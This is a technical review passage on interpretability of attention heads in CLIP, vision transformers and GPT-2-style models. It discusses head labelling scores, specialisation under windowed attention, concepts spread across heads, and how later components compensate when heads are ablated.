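TextSpan's lists for CLIP also include heads with no obvious theme. Gandelsman and colleagues offer three possible explanations: the heads may not correspond to any coherent property, the pool of descriptions may lack the right property, or several heads may have a coherent role only when their outputs are taken together.

The second explanation is the easiest to check. It holds if the images at one end of a head's main output direction share a visible property that no sentence in the pool describes. Checking the third requires decomposing sums of heads. If both checks find nothing, incoherence becomes more likely, though no finite list of descriptions can prove it.

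Such heads are more common in some models than in others. In *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models*, Madasu, Lal and colleagues (2024) ran TextSpan on the last four layers of six CLIP models. They then gave ChatGPT five hand-labelled examples and had it give each head a label, such as "colours". Their entanglement score measures how often, on average, heads share a label. Their association score is the share of heads with at least three descriptions judged by hand to fit the label.

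| Model | Training data | Entanglement | Association |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI | 0.437 | 0.437 |
| ViT-B/32 | DataComp | 0.520 | 0.145 |
| ViT-B/16 | OpenAI | 0.500 | 0.354 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 0.541 | 0.166 |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 0.359 | 0.453 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 0.343 | 0.562 |

The larger models have lower entanglement and higher association. (One sentence in the paper describes OpenAI's larger model as more entangled than its smaller ones, but by its scores it is less entangled.) Even in the best model, 28 of the 64 heads fail the fairly lenient test of three matching descriptions, and in the worst, 41 of 48 fail.

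Much of the published evidence for neatly labelled CLIP heads comes from ViT-L trained on LAION-2B, the model with the best scores on both measures. Heads in smaller CLIP models will probably be harder to label neatly. The entanglement score depends on how broad ChatGPT's labels are. Two heads labelled "colours" might handle the same colours, or one might handle red and the other sepia.

### How attention design affects specialisation

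*Semantic Head Specialization Guides Hybrid ViT Attention for Multimodal LLMs* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026; not the Lorsa team) links head specialisation in image encoders to which patches can attend to which. Under full attention, every patch can attend to the whole image. Some encoders save computation by dividing the image into separate windows in most layers, so a patch in those layers attends only within its window.

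The researchers measured how much attention each patch receives from a head. They then calculated the chance that a random patch from a foreground object receives more than a random background patch. A head may attend more to either type of patch, so its score is this chance or 1 minus it, whichever is larger. A score of 0.5 means that neither type tends to receive more attention. The SHS-Index is the average score over images, layers and heads.

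Two 32-layer encoders were trained on the same data, one with full attention in every layer and the other with attention limited to separate windows in 28 layers. The index was 0.606 for full attention and 0.577 for windows. Letting the windows overlap raised the windowed encoder's index to 0.588, and also arranging the patches row by row, so that neighbours in the sequence are mostly neighbours in the image, raised it to 0.600. Published encoders show the same split, with eleven full-attention encoders scoring between 0.610 and 0.648 and five windowed ones between 0.584 and 0.586.

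The split is consistent, but even under full attention the average head is only modestly better than chance at separating object from background. Across eight designs, the specialisation index had a correlation of 0.86 with benchmark performance, but this correlation fell to 0.66 at a later checkpoint. More specialisation is not always better, since the design with the highest index did worse on image tasks than ordinary full attention. Each design had only one training run.

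In the same work, He and colleagues mean-ablated the eight heads they describe as most specialised and, separately, the eight least specialised. The average score over 23 tasks fell by 1.25 points without the most specialised heads and by 1.07 without the least specialised. Removing all 16 lowered the score by 16.7 points on a text-reading benchmark and by 13.1 on a visual search task. They conclude that specialisation is a collective property and that individual heads are interchangeable.

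Two problems make the test less decisive. They chose the second group by taking the heads least likely to prefer the object, but a head that is very unlikely to prefer the object specialises in the background. The test may therefore have compared object heads with background heads and included no unspecialised heads. They also report the effect of removing all 16 heads for only four tasks, one of which showed no loss, so those results can't be compared with the 23-task averages.

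Training can also encourage specialisation. *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (2026) uses losses that reward heads for attending to different regions, and reports gains in segmentation and object discovery. The paper suggests, but does not show, that switching off single heads could change what such a model focuses on. Both papers measure where heads attend rather than what they write, and a head that attends to objects might write their colour, shape or something else.

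### One head with several concepts

A head that serves two concepts can rank near the top for both, but it can appear to serve only one if the inputs use only one of its roles. For example, suppose a head writes colours on questions about appearance and dates on questions about history. Colour words might explain 60% of its output on 500 colour questions, but about 30% on an even mix of the two types, if the outputs have equal length. Kissane and colleagues estimate that about 90% of GPT-2 small's heads have at least two roles, which suggests that such heads are the norm.

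Running SOMP with the full vocabulary on a broad set of inputs should bring up the date words. The decisive test is then to ablate the head and measure the model's answers to history questions. If they get worse, a narrower intervention may help, which removes only the part of the output that lies along the concept's directions:

$$a' = a - P\,a$$

Here $P$ projects onto the rows for the colour words. If this reduces colour words without harming the history answers, the two roles can be separated within the head. The method won't work well if the rows for dates and colours overlap strongly.

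### One concept across several heads

When many heads each write a little of a concept, the score curve is flat and every individual share is low. The problem is worse when the heads' other outputs cancel. Suppose the first coordinate stands for colour, and two heads write $(1,3)$ and $(1,-3)$. Colour explains only 10% of each output, so a ranking of single heads would put both far down the list. But later layers receive their sum, $(2,0)$, which is pure colour. The third of TextSpan's explanations describes this situation, and Lorsa's units that draw equally on two original heads are a milder version of it.

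Decomposing sums of heads would reveal a concept that is not confined to a few heads, and it needs no new runs if the heads' outputs were saved. A sensible first step is to decompose the sum of all the heads in each layer, which gives only 32 matrices in Mistral 7B. If colour words explain much more of a layer's sum than of any single head in it, pairs of heads within that layer are worth trying. Each layer has 496 pairs, so some will score well by chance, and the best ones need to be checked on new inputs.

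Ablating heads is a second way to test how a concept is distributed among them. If several heads can each supply the colour, only ablating them together does much damage. For a concept spread thinly over hundreds of heads, the damage keeps growing as more heads are ablated beyond the first few. The texture task in LLaVA-NeXT-7B may be an example.

For a concept spread across many heads, CODEC offers an alternative unit, using an autoencoder to group activations that jointly drive the output, regardless of which heads they belong to. Ablating a whole attention layer of ViT-B lowers performance by only about 10%. In the last few layers, ablating the groups tied to one image class hurt that class more than others, and the gap was roughly half the largest possible.

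### When later heads compensate

Self-repair is the tendency of later components to make up for part of what an ablation removes. The classic case is the John and Mary task in GPT-2 small, where three "name mover" heads copy the right name to the output. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured a lead of 2.57 logits for the right name before ablation. Ablating all three heads lowered it only to 2.29. Eight backup heads, already known from earlier work, increased their direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68.

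A sparse ranking that uses a list of names should still put the name movers near the top, since they write names. The ablation test is misleading because it makes them look almost dispensable. The backups may do too little in the intact model to rank at all. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant head in its activations, its slope and its single-ablation effect. A share computed from the intact model's outputs can't separate them either.

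Their remedy, CoAx, measures each head's ablation effect twice:

$$\text{score}(u) = E(u \mid S \text{ removed}) - E(u \mid S \text{ present})$$

where $S$ is the set of heads already found and $E$ is the size of the change in the model's predictions when head $u$ goes too. With the name movers as $S$, this score identified the backups with an AUC of 0.941, against 0.665 for the best score from the intact model. Removing other trios of heads from similar depths, with similar effects on the output, gave just 0.40, so the result depended on which heads were missing.

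To confirm that the selected heads did the repairing, the researchers ablated the name movers again but held CoAx's top eight heads at their original outputs. The lead shrank by a further 0.90 logits. Over 12 other cases, however, CoAx's scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.12 with measured repair.

Someone with a sparse ranking can more simply ablate the selected heads, record all the later heads again on the same inputs, and see which ones now write more of the concept. For 500 inputs, this takes 500 more runs. A very similar measure, the change in each head's direct contribution to the names, identified the backup heads in GPT-2 small with an AUC of 0.971. It requires knowing the relevant output direction in advance, which a word list provides.

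### Why the compensation happens

Backup heads that switch on after a failure are only one of several processes that can compensate for removed heads. *Copy Suppression* attributes 39% of the self-repair on the John and Mary task to two negative heads, which have less to suppress once the name movers are gone. *The Hydra Effect* describes something similar in late MLPs. The model in that paper was trained without dropout, which randomly disables units during training, so this obvious reason for a model to learn redundancy doesn't apply.

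Part of the compensation doesn't involve any later head or MLP. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* attributes perhaps 30% of it to the final normalisation. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so dividing by its size scales up everything that remains. If $S$ and $S'$ are the sizes before and after, and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect, a last-layer head with nothing after it changes the logit by

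$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

With a logit of 15, a direct effect of 0.5 and a ratio of 1.02, the change is 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so more than half of the head's effect seems to vanish. The amount of repair also varies widely from token to token, and some ablations even improve the prediction, so a test on a handful of prompts is of almost no use. Normalisation does not explain the backups in GPT-2 small, however, because they kept about 80% of their increase when Gong and colleagues held it fixed.

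Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, go further and argue that nothing switches on at all. They studied four models judging statements true or false. In each, one or two MLP neurons carried about half of the difference between the two answers. Instead of deleting this signal, the researchers varied its strength $\lambda$ from +1 (normal) through 0 (halfway between a true and a matching false statement) to −1 (fully swapped), and measured the contribution $E_r$ of each later unit $r$:

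$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

A unit that switches on after a failure would give a flat line with a bend. The measured lines were roughly straight and predicted the results at intermediate doses well. Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative in 52 of these, which means the unit always counteracts the signal, and does so less when the signal weakens. On the John and Mary task, seven of the ten heads that could be tested followed the same rule, all with negative slopes.

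This fits Gong and colleagues' finding that the backup heads respond more as more name movers are removed. But the main evidence comes from one true-or-false task and from units whose weights point to words about truth or falsity, so it may not cover every kind of self-repair. If Ahmad and colleagues are right, some compensating heads should be identifiable before any ablation because they write the concept with a negative sign.

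Their scale also exposes a weakness of zero ablation. Suppose a neuron activates at 4 on true statements and 2 on false ones. Setting it to zero makes every statement look more false than any normal one, at three times the usual distance from the midpoint, instead of removing the signal. Mean ablation puts the activation near the midpoint on average, so it is better for measuring compensation.

### What control requires

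A short list of heads can still be useful when many other heads also carry the concept. Inverting eight heads in LLaVA-NeXT-7B removed most of the colour words from its captions with little loss of quality, and that result holds even if 200 others also contribute colour information. Steering a model only requires heads that have enough influence on the concept and little on everything else.

Compensation by later units doesn't rule out control either. If they respond in proportion, they should cancel about the same fraction of an inversion as of an ablation, and since an inversion is twice as large, its net effect should still be larger. Ahmad and colleagues also found that the response levels off beyond a full swap, so later units may cancel a smaller fraction of stronger interventions. However, stronger interventions also make the internal state less natural, which raises the risk of side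 effects.

Whether a concept is confined to the identified heads matters when someone claims to have removed it. If a company ablates eight heads and announces that its model can no longer produce toxic text, it is claiming that no other heads can take over their role. A drop in toxic words on the test prompts doesn't establish that. The company would at least have to record the outputs of the remaining heads after the ablation, remove any heads that now contribute more to toxic words, and test again with a different kind of prompt.
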